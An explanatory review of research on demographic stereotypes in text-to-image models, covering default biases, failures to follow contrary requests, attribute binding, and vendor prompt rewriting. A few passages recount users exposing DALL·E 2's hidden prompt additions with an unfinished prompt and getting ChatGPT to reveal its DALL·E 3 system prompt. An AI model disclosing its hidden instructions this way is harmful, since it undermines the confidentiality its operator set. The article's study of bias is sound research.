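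The gender gap is fairly small on average but varies greatly between models. Seedream 5.0's score corresponds to one gender helping about 2.6 times as often as the other, compared with about 1.1 times for GPT Image 1.5. FLUX.1-dev had some of the most lopsided results for who appeared but some of the smaller gaps in who helped. Balancing the people in a model's pictures therefore wouldn't necessarily balance what they do.

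Tang and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour by training an artificial word for each scenario on pictures in which men and women acted in similar ways, then adding it to the prompt. In FLUX.1-dev this reduced the gender gap in helping by 78%, compared with 27% for an ethical instruction in plain English. In Qwen-Image-2512 the reductions were only 16% and 5%, respectively.

### When a setting is a stereotype

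When a prompt asks for an elderly Japanese man without naming a setting, the model has to choose one, and a Japanese park is a reasonable choice. Using the same background for every nationality would not be neutral either. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's kitchens and front doors looked North American when the prompt named no nationality, so a model whose backgrounds were unaffected by nationality might put everyone in an American house. Studies therefore need a way to separate useful context from stereotype, and each does it differently.

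Jha and colleagues use a list of stereotypes that people are known to hold, so they don't count every correlation as a bias. The list doesn't show whether an attribute is inaccurate or unwelcome. They say that not all such attributes are undesirable, and that this depends on how people will use the picture. Tang and colleagues measure distance from equal shares. This works well for who helps, because there is little reason to want women to help less often, but less well for who gets hurt.

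Choi and colleagues accept that groups may really prefer different products, and object only when a model exaggerates the difference. They don't measure what people actually buy, so in most cases they can't say how much a model exaggerates. Completely uniform results are clearly exaggerated, though, because no plausible survey would find that every woman wants a rose gold laptop. Such results also leave the user with nothing to choose from.

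By that standard, a few of Choi and colleagues' examples look harmless. GPT Image-1 often gave laptops for the elderly larger keys, which some older users would appreciate. Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups, which the researchers call the most extreme bias in their study. This may be a sensible reading of an odd prompt, since drinking cups aren't normally made for one gender.

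The Japanese park would become a stereotype if the model used it every time, or if it still appeared when the user asked for a park in Chicago. OpenAI and Leaver and Srdarov published only a few images, so variety is hard to judge. The second test, whether the model follows the prompt, needs no statistics about the real world, because the user has said what the picture should show. Stable Diffusion clearly fails this test with the African man's mansion, because the prompt asked for a mansion and some African men do own them.

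## Whether a model follows a request that contradicts its default

Stable Diffusion's failure to draw an African man's mansion casts doubt on the usual advice to fix a stereotype by writing a more specific prompt. The advice works only if an attribute in the prompt replaces the default. For gender, it often does. The images that Seshadri and colleagues generated from gendered training captions nearly always showed the same gender as the training image, but many of those captions probably asked for what the model would have drawn anyway. Dai and colleagues ran a stricter test with the 1,831 scenes of their benchmark, measuring the default in a scene and then asking for the opposite in the same scene.

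### How the benchmark makes and judges a scene

The scenes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs that researchers use to test language models for stereotypes. In one pair, either Jerome or Tom "was very fast and athletic", and the names imply a Black man and a white man. A picture can't show a name, so Dai and colleagues converted the pair into image prompts:

1. A language model identified the subject of the stereotype (someone fast and athletic) and the two attributes it contrasts (a Black person and a white person).
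2. The same model wrote a neutral prompt, "A person sprinting on a track field", and two more that specify a Black person (the stereotype) or a white person (the anti-stereotype).
3. Qwen-Image, an open model, made three images from each prompt, using the same three seeds each time.
4. Two vision-language models scored every image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype.

These scores determined which scenes entered the benchmark. If sₙ, sₛ and sₐ are the scores of the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype images, the scene's lean is

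Δ = |sₙ − sₐ| − |sₙ − sₛ|

For example, if the neutral image scores 4, the stereotype image 5 and the anti-stereotype image 1, the neutral image is 3 points from the anti-stereotype image and 1 point from the stereotype image. Δ is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, which means the neutral image is closer to the stereotype. A scene was kept if its average lean over the three seeds was positive according to either judge.

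To test whether the model followed a request, Dai and colleagues asked a judge a different question. The judge saw one image, without the prompt, and chose whether it showed a Black person, a white person or neither, with the first two options in random order. The default rate is the share of images from the neutral prompt that show the stereotype. The success rate is the share of images from the other two prompts that show the requested attribute.

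### What happened when the prompt named the attribute

When the prompt was neutral, Qwen-Image's images showed the stereotype in 52% of cases and the opposite in 5%. In the rest, the judge could see neither attribute. Requesting the opposite raised its share to 48.1% and cut the stereotype's share to 17%. Requests for the stereotype succeeded more often, 72.0% of the time.

The gap between the two kinds of request depended on how strong the default was. Dai and colleagues grouped the scenes by how many of the three neutral images showed the stereotype, and repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 3:

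| Model | Neutral images showing the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype requests that succeeded | Contrary requests that succeeded | Contrary requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 788 | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
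| Stable Diffusion 3 | One or two | 414 | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | All three | 614 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

The 97% for Qwen-Image is unsurprising, because it draws the stereotype in these scenes even from a neutral prompt. Qwen-Image followed contrary requests almost equally often whether its default was moderate or strong, but it failed in different ways. With a strong default, 31% of the images that should have contradicted the stereotype showed it anyway. Stable Diffusion 3 did worse, responding to contrary requests in its strongest group with the stereotype more often than the requested attribute.

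The flat success rates understate the default's effect, because the judge saw neither attribute in many images from the groups with weaker defaults. With those images excluded, Qwen-Image followed 93% of contrary requests where it had no default, 81% where the default was moderate and 63% where it was strong. For Stable Diffusion 3, the shares were 87%, 62% and 44%. These figures overstate how often the models succeed, since some of the excluded images are real failures, but they show that the models follow contrary requests less often as the default gets stronger.

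The results held when Dai and colleagues generated new images for 300 of the scenes with different seeds. In the group with the strongest defaults, contrary requests succeeded 51.9% of the time and produced the stereotype 32.3% of the time. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the success rates in that group were 97% for stereotype requests and 59% for contrary ones.

An average success rate of 54% doesn't show whether trying again will help, because it can combine scenes that nearly always work with scenes that never do. If every attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, three attempts would all fail only about one time in ten. But some scenes may fail every time. Qwen-Image drew men for "a mover helping with relocation", and for "a woman mover helping with relocation" it still drew a man in every image that Dai and colleagues sampled, so trying again would probably not have helped.

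### Commercial systems with neutral prompts

Dai and colleagues also gave the neutral prompts to GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, two commercial systems that may not be diffusion models. They scored the images from 0 to 5 for stereotyping and checked how often the images matched the prompt:

| Model | Stereotype score | Images matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% |
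| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% |

GPT Image 2 matched the prompts best and had the highest stereotype score. A neutral prompt doesn't mention the attribute, so a model can match it perfectly and still show the stereotype in every image. GPT Image 2 scored higher than Qwen-Image even though the scenes were chosen for Qwen-Image's defaults, which should have raised Qwen-Image's score relative to the others. The comparison with Stable Diffusion 3 is less clear because weak prompt following may have lowered that model's stereotype score. An image that misses the scene has less opportunity to show the stereotype.

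Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race, so its score covers a different set of prompts. Some of the prompts it refused barely described a picture, such as "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", so a refusal isn't always a sign of excessive caution.

Neither commercial system received the prompts that name an attribute. GPT Image 2's 99.6% therefore measures only how reliably it draws what a neutral prompt describes, not whether it would draw a mover as a woman on request.

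### How far the results generalise

The selection of scenes matters most for the overall gap of 24 percentage points. Only about a third of the 4,705 candidate scenes leaned towards the stereotype on Qwen-Image, according to one of the judges. Dai and colleagues retested 300 of the rejected scenes with new seeds. In the 277 that had shown no default, contrary requests succeeded slightly more often than stereotype requests (53.5% against 45.2%). A random sample of candidates would therefore have shown a much smaller gap. The benchmark provides evidence that contrary requests are harder where a model already has a default, but not that they are harder in general.

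The selection rule could also have excluded some failures. If Qwen-Image completely ignores a contrary request, all three versions of the scene look alike and get similar scores. The lean is then close to zero, and the scene can drop out of the benchmark. Small differences between the scores can keep such a scene in, which may be why the mover scene remained.

Default strength is correlated with failure but may not cause it, since the contrary attribute might be harder to draw in scenes with strong defaults for some other reason. The wording of the neutral prompts may also contribute to failure. In a sample of 300 candidates, a language model flagged 63% of the neutral prompts as containing a cue for one side or the other. In those scenes, other words in the prompt may work against a contrary request, in addition to the model's default.

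Some attributes can't be read from an image. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, both explicit prompts succeeded on the same seed in at most 12% of cases. A "straight man" painting in a studio need not look different from a "gay man" doing the same. Dai and colleagues use the 151 scenes in these four categories only for diagnosis. Leaving them out raises the success rate of requests that contradict Qwen-Image's strong defaults only slightly, from 53.5% to 54.2%.

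Even the other categories include attributes that are hard to see. The largest, professions, has 698 scenes, including one that contrasts a smart chess player with a dumb one. The gender category includes a scene that contrasts wealthy gentlemen with homeless ones. The 48.1% therefore averages over many kinds of contrast, and a request for a female mechanic or an elderly gamer may have a higher or lower chance of success.

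Luo and colleagues tested explicit requests for demographic groups more directly, giving eight older diffusion models prompts such as "a male nurse". The models generally did well when the prompt specified sex and worse when it specified age. All of them had trouble with prompts about two people in a relationship. So for ordinary portraits of one person, asking for a man or a woman is among the more reliable ways to override a default.

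### Attributes that reach the wrong person

When a prompt describes two people, the model has to know what the words mean and also match each description to the right figure, which researchers call attribute binding. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) sorts the failures into three types: an attribute can end up on the wrong object, affect the background or something the prompt never mentioned, or have no effect.

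In a well-documented early case, Alenichev tried to make Midjourney show Black African doctors treating white children. *Reflections before the storm* (Alenichev, Kingori and Grietens, 2023) presented the case as a warning about images of global health. The Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre at Oxford, reports that the researchers used Midjourney 5.1, which came out in May 2023. One of their prompts, "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism", produced a picture of a white doctor helping Black children, with the two races swapped.

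However, complete swaps, with white doctors and Black children, were unusual. According to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 images, or about 6%. The children were almost always Black. In most images, then, the doctor matched the request, but the word "white" had no effect on the children.

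Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it had difficulty combining them. Requests for traditional African healers helping white children produced 152 images, only one of which showed a Black healer with a white child. Another 25 showed white men in beads and brightly patterned clothes, so the word "African" seems to have affected the men's clothing but not their race. Alenichev told Michigan Public that this was not a rigorous study, and the results come from a version of Midjourney that is now more than three years old.

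The errors tend to go in one direction, so random mix-ups between the two figures can't be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues show models failing to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but succeeding when the races are reversed. Both prompts contain the same words, so random errors should spoil them equally often. A better explanation is that weak binding leaves it unclear which person should get each attribute, and the model then defaults to the combination it treats as more typical. These are example pictures without a failure rate for each pairing, so the size of the difference is unclear.

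Newer systems also mix up the features of different people. *MultiBind* (2026) tests this by giving models reference pictures of several people who should appear together in a new image. In one version of the test, Nano Banana Pro reproduced 80.9% of the faces, GPT Image 1.5 reproduced 74.9% and Qwen-Image-Edit only 41.7%. The results show that keeping several people's features apart is difficult even when a model has a picture of each person, though the test doesn't measure how models handle words such as "Black" and "white".

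### When two roles appear together

Adding a second person to an image can also bring out a stereotype that a portrait of one person doesn't show. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of two people, one in a job stereotyped as male and the other in a job stereotyped as female. The prompts didn't specify either person's gender, so the study tested the model's default rather than its response to explicit requests. For comparison, they generated three images of each role alone. They mainly used human annotators to label gender.

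Their stereotype score is the percentage of people who match the stereotype for their job minus the percentage who don't. Converting these scores into shares shows what changed:

| | Stereotypically male jobs: men | Stereotypically female jobs: women |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 35% | 75% |
| Two people | 75% | 72.5% |

In single portraits, DALL·E 3 mostly drew women whichever kind of job the prompt named. When it drew two people together, it mostly gave the stereotypically male job to a man. The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, with managers and assistants in the same field. The single portraits may have shown so many women because ChatGPT added demographic words to the prompts, which might work less well for two people.

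Pairing a CEO with an assistant seems to give DALL·E 3 another cue for gender, and a prompt for a female CEO with a male assistant has to override that cue for both people at once. The single portraits alone would have suggested that DALL·E 3 was free of the stereotype of the male CEO. Wan and Chang also planned to test Stable Diffusion 2, but it failed to draw two people in most cases.

### Nouns that already carry the attribute

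A likely explanation for the result with the woman mover is that the model has learned "mover" as a description of a man, which conflicts with the gender in the prompt. Binding errors between people can't explain it, because she is the only person in the prompt.

Some nouns do seem to be this strongly associated with an attribute. In *ContextBias*, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image each made 180 pictures of a dancer, and every one showed a woman, whether the prompt gave no setting, a setting related to dancing or an unrelated one. The study didn't test how often these models would draw a male dancer on request, but the word "male" would have to overcome a default that held in all 180 of each model's images.

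The requested attribute can also change only part of the person. Bianchi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion tended to draw people with dark skin for "a poor person", so they tried "a white poor person". Most of the people still had dark skin, but some now had features such as blue eyes. With "a white terrorist", many of the men still had long beards. Each prompt described only one person, so the model evidently applied "white" to the right one, but the word didn't remove the features the model associated with the noun.

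Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, studied how words combine in this way in Stable Diffusion 1.5. One of their prompts, "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", tends to produce women. In the text encoder, "pink" was close to a vector representing women, while "hat" was closer to one representing men. They removed the "woman" component of selected words' vectors and generated the picture again. Changing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone had little effect, but changing the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" made the person look male.

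Li and colleagues connect this result to information leaking between neighbouring words, so removing an association from one word leaves it in the others. This would help explain why adding one contrary word to a prompt isn't always enough. But a stronger edit, which changed both phrases at once, produced a hat with nobody wearing it, apparently because the vector for "woman" also encodes the idea of a person.

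The evidence for leaking comes mainly from example images, and the prompts didn't specify gender. Counts of men and women show that adding clothing or objects to a prompt can make the default gender split more or less even. Adding a scarf to prompts for an assistant made the split much more lopsided, while adding a briefcase to prompts for a secretary made it more even. Averaged over the occupations tested, the imbalance was 0.69 both with and without the added items, on a scale where 0 is an even split. Extra words therefore don't always strengthen a stereotype, but any of them may support or oppose the attribute the user requested.

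### Combinations the model has rarely seen

A model might also fail because its training data contains few examples of the requested combination. Li and colleagues noticed that assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors among fields and trees, and suggest that pictures of pink hats in offices are rare. Luo and colleagues attribute the poor results for relationships to a shortage of varied training pictures of more than one person. Both explanations are plausible but untested, because neither group counted such pictures in the training data.

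Rarity in the training data would explain why a model can draw each part of a request separately but may fail to combine them. The data may include many Black doctors and many white children but few pictures of Black doctors treating white children. Photographs of global health work often show white doctors treating Black children, and a model trained on them would learn who usually gives help as well as what doctors and children look like. In the same experiment, Midjourney generated Black patients in 148 of 150 images of people receiving care for HIV.

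Photographs of an African man and his mansion are rare, but Bianchi and colleagues found some online. The model still failed to generate the scene, so it may need enough examples to outweigh the many pictures that link the same words to poverty.

Michigan Public reports that Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, used Midjourney to make pictures of stylish older Africans on a fashion runway. Prompts such as "elegant African man on the runway" gave him people who looked poor and ragged. He then supplied about 40 reference pictures, some of which he had edited, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows. With these, Midjourney produced the confident, well-dressed models he had asked for.

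## What longer and more detailed prompts do to the attributes left open

The prompt "an elderly female veterinarian" specifies age and gender but leaves skin tone, hairstyle and setting to the model. The extra words may still affect those attributes, making them more varied, less varied or just different.

### Bias scores at four levels of detail

Park and colleagues built a benchmark called CompBias to measure this. They wrote four prompts for each of 256 occupations, 1,024 in all:

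1. the occupation alone ("A botanist")
2. the occupation with one demographic attribute ("An Asian botanist")
3. the same with an action ("An Asian botanist is listening to music")
4. a long description that a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote from the occupation alone

Eight models made ten images from each prompt, and a VLM labelled the people's gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score measures how far the mix of labels is from a uniform one. It runs from 0 to 1 and leaves out any attribute that the prompt states. Park and colleagues give scores by level for six of the models, using labels from a second VLM:

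| Model | Occupation | Plus attribute | Plus action | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 |

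All six models scored higher with the expanded prompts than with the occupation alone, and the average rose from 0.81 to 0.86, though three models' scores dipped at one of the steps. Adding an action made the least difference, about 0.01 on average.

The scores look very high partly because Park and colleagues use three gender categories. A model that drew men and women equally often and nobody in the third category would score about 0.5. The differences between levels are more informative than the scores themselves.

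Park and colleagues also measured the match between image and text with CLIP, and it rose with the level of detail. They suggest a trade-off in which following the prompt more closely can amplify bias. But the longer prompts changed both scores at once, so the pattern doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Naming one attribute

The step from the first level to the second is the cleanest test of spillover, because the prompts differ by only one demographic word. Park and colleagues break down the scores by attribute for two models:

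| | SANA 1.5, occupation | SANA 1.5, plus attribute | Qwen-Image, occupation | Qwen-Image, plus attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Age | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.786 |
| Ethnicity | 0.773 | 0.881 | 0.725 | 0.828 |
| Appearance | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.939 | 0.930 |

Ethnicity became clearly more skewed in both models, while age and appearance became slightly less skewed. Park and colleagues conclude that specifying one attribute can amplify bias in others, but in these two models this happened mostly with ethnicity. Models often drew white women for "a female civil engineer", which fits this pattern.

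The increase may reflect a bias the model already had. If the few women among its civil engineers were already mostly white, adding "female" to the prompt would select them, like the younger veterinarians in the invented example near the start. Testing this would require comparing the women generated without the word "female" to those generated with it, but ten images of a mostly male occupation contain too few women for that. The two levels also cover slightly different occupations, because the ethnicity score for the first includes every occupation, while the score for the second excludes those whose prompt names an ethnicity.

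### Details added by a language model

The expanded prompts are harder to interpret because the language model often added demographic details. It made the credit analyst "a young woman in her late twenties" and referred to the cab driver's "weathered face" and "his" clothes. Of the seven expansions that Park and colleagues print as ordinary examples, one describes a middle-aged man with a beard, another puts the accountant in a tie, and a third asks for the caption "John Doe" beside the actor.

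The credit analyst's prompt specifies a young woman, so an image model that follows it will show one in all ten pictures, making the gender mix as lopsided as possible. Park and colleagues acknowledge the added details and designed this level partly to look for them. The level's score is useful for judging a language model and an image model together, but it can't show that longer prompts strengthen the image model's own defaults.

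Ethnicity provides better evidence of that, because the published expansions mention gender and age but not ethnicity. Qwen-Image's ethnicity score rose from 0.725 with the occupation alone to 0.939 with the expanded prompts, while SANA's rose much less, from 0.773 to 0.827. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives two different overall averages for Qwen-Image's expanded prompts, 0.881 and 0.908.

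### Six pictures from one long prompt

A long prompt can also reduce variety in general. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, using 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words that a language model wrote on 25 photographic themes. They shortened the prompts to the first one, three, five or seven sentences and generated six images from each version, using different seeds. They measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains and here ranges from 1, for six identical images, to 6, for six with nothing in common.

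Variety fell as the prompts got longer in all four models tested: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 Krea, CogView4 and Qwen-Image. Most of the drop came from the first few added sentences. With the full prompts, six pictures contained about as much variety as one or two distinct ones. Average variety scores ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model and how the software compared the images. Four models that Ruan and colleagues class as autoregressive scored between 1.6 and 2.3.

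Much of this narrowing is what the user asked for, since a prompt that specifies a green gown should rule out red ones. But the pictures also became more alike in ways the prompt didn't specify. In an example from FLUX.1 Krea, adding soft daylight and a shimmering silk gown to the prompt also made the hairstyles and backgrounds similar. The Vendi Score compares whole images, so it can't separate the variety the prompt ruled out from the variety lost in attributes the prompt left open. Ruan and colleagues also didn't count the people in the pictures by gender or ethnicity.

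They explain the fall with an inequality from information theory. If c is the short prompt, u the added details and X the image, then

H(X | c, u) ≤ H(X | c)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the image is. The difference between the two sides is the information that the details give about the image, which can't be negative. But the left side is an average over all the details that a prompt might add, weighted by how likely each one is. Any particular detail can make the images more varied.

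### One detailed prompt and many

These results are compatible with the apparently conflicting ones of Adamkiewicz and colleagues, whose images became more varied when they replaced category names with detailed captions. Ruan and colleagues made several images from one long prompt, whereas Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a different caption for each image. For example, suppose that a model draws veterinarians either on farms, where 95% are men, or in cat clinics, where 95% are women. When the prompt doesn't specify a place, the model chooses a farm five times out of six, so 80% of the veterinarians are men.

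| Images | Men | Normalised entropy of gender |
|---|---|---|
| "a veterinarian" | 80% | 0.72 |
| "a veterinarian on a farm" | 95% | 0.29 |
| "a veterinarian in a cat clinic" | 5% | 0.29 |
| Equal numbers from the two detailed prompts | 50% | 1.00 |

Each detailed prompt gives results less varied in gender than the plain one does, but the combined results are more varied. A user who types one of the detailed prompts gets almost only men or almost only women. A dataset built from both is evenly split, but that balance can hide a stereotype about who works where, since nearly all the men are on farms and nearly all the women are with cats.

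The set also depends on which details people choose. Prompts for a farm and a racing stable might both produce men, so combining their images would add very little variety. A prompt for a third setting might produce an even split of men and women by itself, which would make its images more varied than those from the plain prompt.

Images generated from one prompt tend to be less diverse than images generated from several. Rassin and colleagues scored the diversity of twelve models' images and found an average of 0.44 within one prompt and 0.57 across six. In one test, Adamkiewicz and colleagues used only 100 captions per category and generated five images from each. For the models that had gained most from captions, such as Qwen-Image, these images were less useful for training classifiers than images that each had their own caption.

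Ruan and colleagues rephrased each long prompt in several ways and generated images from the different versions. This raised the variety of Qwen-Image's pictures from 1.32 to 4.09 on one of their two measures. But the score for how well the pictures matched the original prompt fell from 87 to 42 out of 100, so much of the added variety came from pictures that no longer showed the requested scene. Their own method, PromptMoG, makes small random changes to the text vectors before generating each picture. It kept the matching score at 85 but raised variety only to 1.49.

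### Words that change gender without naming it

In the veterinarian example, the place affects gender because the model associates the two. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, looked for words with this effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They had a language model write prompts while trying to avoid any mention of gender. As it wrote, classifiers inside the image model estimated whether each possible continuation would produce a man or a woman. The search kept the continuations with the highest values of

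log P(s) + λ log P(a | s)

where P(s) is how natural the prompt s is according to the language model, and P(a | s) is the estimated chance that the image shows the target gender a. A larger λ puts more weight on gender and less on natural wording.

Adding a short phrase to a prompt could greatly change how often the images showed men or women. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men in 58% of its pictures of artists. Adding "focusing intently" raised this to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced women in 84% of pictures. For scientists, adding "with intense focus" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Words such as "computer", "saxophone" and "thoughtful" tended to appear in prompts that produced men, and "library", "garden" and "cozy" in prompts that produced women. These are correlations, so some of the words may just appear alongside others that cause the shift.

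Plitsis and colleagues compared the search with three other sources of prompts, making ten images from each prompt. The first two sources didn't aim for either gender, while the others produced separate prompts for men and women:

| Source of prompts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Standard list of occupations | 53% | 47% |
| Language model | 69% | 27% |
| Language model told to favour one gender subtly | 85% | 46% |
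| Automated search, strong setting | 91% | 66% |

The search made the biggest difference when the target was women. It produced women in two thirds of the pictures, while the language model's own attempts at subtle bias did no better than the standard list. The search was less successful with race, where prompts meant to produce Black people did so 27% of the time, compared with 10% for the standard list.

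Some of these prompts still hint at a gender. English speakers apply "ethereally beautiful" mostly to women, so a human illustrator might well draw a woman too. Plitsis and colleagues filtered out prompts that revealed the gender, removing 16–17% of those from the search's strong setting, but one of their published examples still describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being".

The search looks for the most lopsided results, so it measures how far a phrase can shift gender, not how often ordinary users' prompts do. Testing only plain occupation names can still miss a large gender skew. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that was trained further to balance gender produced 49% men with the standard prompts but 76% with prompts from the search.

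### Changing the scene

The effect of changing the scene can be much smaller. Across the three conditions in *ContextBias* (no setting, a related setting and an unrelated setting), nurses were women in 99% of images from each of the four models. Carpenters were men in 97–100% of images and mechanics in 94–100%, depending on the model. The share changed by at most 8 percentage points between conditions for any of these occupations. All three come from a selection of examples with stable associations, so the shares for most roles may change more.

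Averaged across all the roles, adding an unrelated setting made pictures of each role slightly more varied but pictures of different roles more alike. The study scores concentration as one minus normalised entropy, so a higher score means more uniform images, and averages it over 30 attributes that include lighting and camera angle as well as gender. For individual roles, concentration fell from 0.724 without a setting to 0.694 in unrelated settings. With images from all roles pooled, it rose from 0.452 to 0.499. This pattern is the reverse of the veterinarian example, where each detailed prompt produced less varied images but the combined set was more varied.

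These stable defaults are compatible with the large shifts that Plitsis and colleagues found. Artists started near an even gender split, which could shift either way, whereas nearly all mechanics were already men. The wording also differed, because Plitsis and colleagues searched for phrases that would shift gender, while *ContextBias* removed settings that might trigger stereotypes. The evidence suggests that an ordinary change of scene seldom overcomes a very strong default, but a few suggestive words can shift a weaker one. There are exceptions, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which showed mechanics as women much more often when Seshadri and colleagues added "at work" to the prompt.

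### Detail about less familiar cultures

Sometimes a prompt needs more detail because the model doesn't recognise what the user has named. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied this with 300 cultural items from 64 countries, including foods, clothes, buildings and celebrations. They varied whether the prompt gave the item's name, country and category to see what each addition changed.

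One of the items is banku, which the benchmark classes as a type of dumpling from Ghana. When the prompt gave only the name, the model produced an image of a bank. Adding "Ghana" produced an image of a man. The image resembled the food only when the prompt also said that banku was a dumpling, and even then a Ghanaian rater said it looked like a generic dumpling. Adding "dumpling" corrected the most obvious mistake, but the model filled in the remaining details from its default for dumplings.

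Rege and colleagues turned this idea into a score. They compare images made from the item's name alone with images made from its category, assuming that a model that has learned the item will produce similar images either way. Pierogi scored 0.83 and banku 0.49. They report that such scores agree with human judgements much better than earlier automatic measures do. However, a model that produced the same generic dumpling for every dish would also score highly, so the measure is better at detecting unrecognised names than at checking whether the images are accurate.

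More detailed prompts didn't always help. DALL·E 3 drew ceramic diyas, a type of oil lamp, accurately from the name alone. A jebena is an Ethiopian coffee pot, but the model's pictures for "jebena, from Ethiopia" didn't look like pottery, and Rege and colleagues report that adding detail to the prompt didn't fix them. Adding detail did improve the pictures of a Greek amphora, but they still lacked features specific to that kind of vase.

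## Products that rewrite vague prompts before drawing

A company that runs an image generator doesn't have to wait for users to write more specific prompts. It can add the missing attributes itself, in three steps:

1. A program checks whether the prompt describes people without stating attributes such as gender or race.
2. It adds values for those attributes, drawn from a mix that the company has chosen.
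3. It sends the new text to the image generator in place of the user's.

If c is the user's prompt and r a rewritten version, the default for attribute a becomes

p(a | c) = Σᵣ p(a | r) · p(r | c)

The company controls p(r | c), the chance that a user's prompt c is rewritten as r. If the generator always follows r, the images show the same mix of people as the rewritten prompts, regardless of the generator's defaults. If it doesn't, those defaults still affect the mix. Suppose a generator draws only men as movers, and the company adds "male" to half the prompts and "female" to the other half. If the generator follows "female" 54% of the time, which is about how often Qwen-Image followed requests that contradicted its strongest defaults, and draws men otherwise, only 27% of the movers will be women.

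### DALL·E 2 and the talking signs

OpenAI began rewriting vague prompts in DALL·E 2 in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave only this ratio, so the share of users who said this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also didn't explain how the technique worked.

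Users soon worked out that DALL·E 2 was adding words to their prompts. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio typed the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement. DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian", because the generator treats a word added to the end of that prompt as the text of the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, including a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to the magazine that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

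Those weights should have produced about as many women as men. Yet Fraser and colleagues found that in late 2022 DALL·E 2 still drew mostly men when asked for portraits of people described by a character trait. Baio concluded from his experiment that OpenAI added words to only some prompts, which may be one reason.

### How ChatGPT writes prompts for DALL·E 3

In October 2023, OpenAI made prompt rewriting a standard part of image generation with DALL·E 3. When a user asked ChatGPT for a picture, the language model GPT-4 wrote a longer description and sent it to the image generator. OpenAI wanted the extra detail to make the pictures more compelling, but rewriting also let OpenAI add demographic attributes.

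When a small group of alpha users tried an early version of DALL·E 3, the people in their images were mostly white, young and female. In response, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe more diverse people. If a request was ungrounded, meaning it left out attributes such as gender and race, ChatGPT added them before sending the prompt to DALL·E 3. The alpha images came from real requests, some of which may have asked for women, so they are weaker evidence of a default than a test with neutral prompts would be.

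The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed what appear to be these instructions. OpenAI had not confirmed them, but ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts when asked. The instructions required ChatGPT to state the "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms", to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race, and to keep the original intent and the number of people requested.

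By default, ChatGPT had to write four captions per request and make them as diverse as possible. A language model that writes all four captions together can make sure they differ. If a program instead adds a random gender to each caption independently, with equal chances, four pictures of a firefighter will all show the same gender one time in eight.

To evaluate the rewriting, OpenAI checked whether ChatGPT had modified the right prompts and which races and genders it had added. It also tried passing ChatGPT's text through a second language model:

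| Second rewriting model | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (deployed) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

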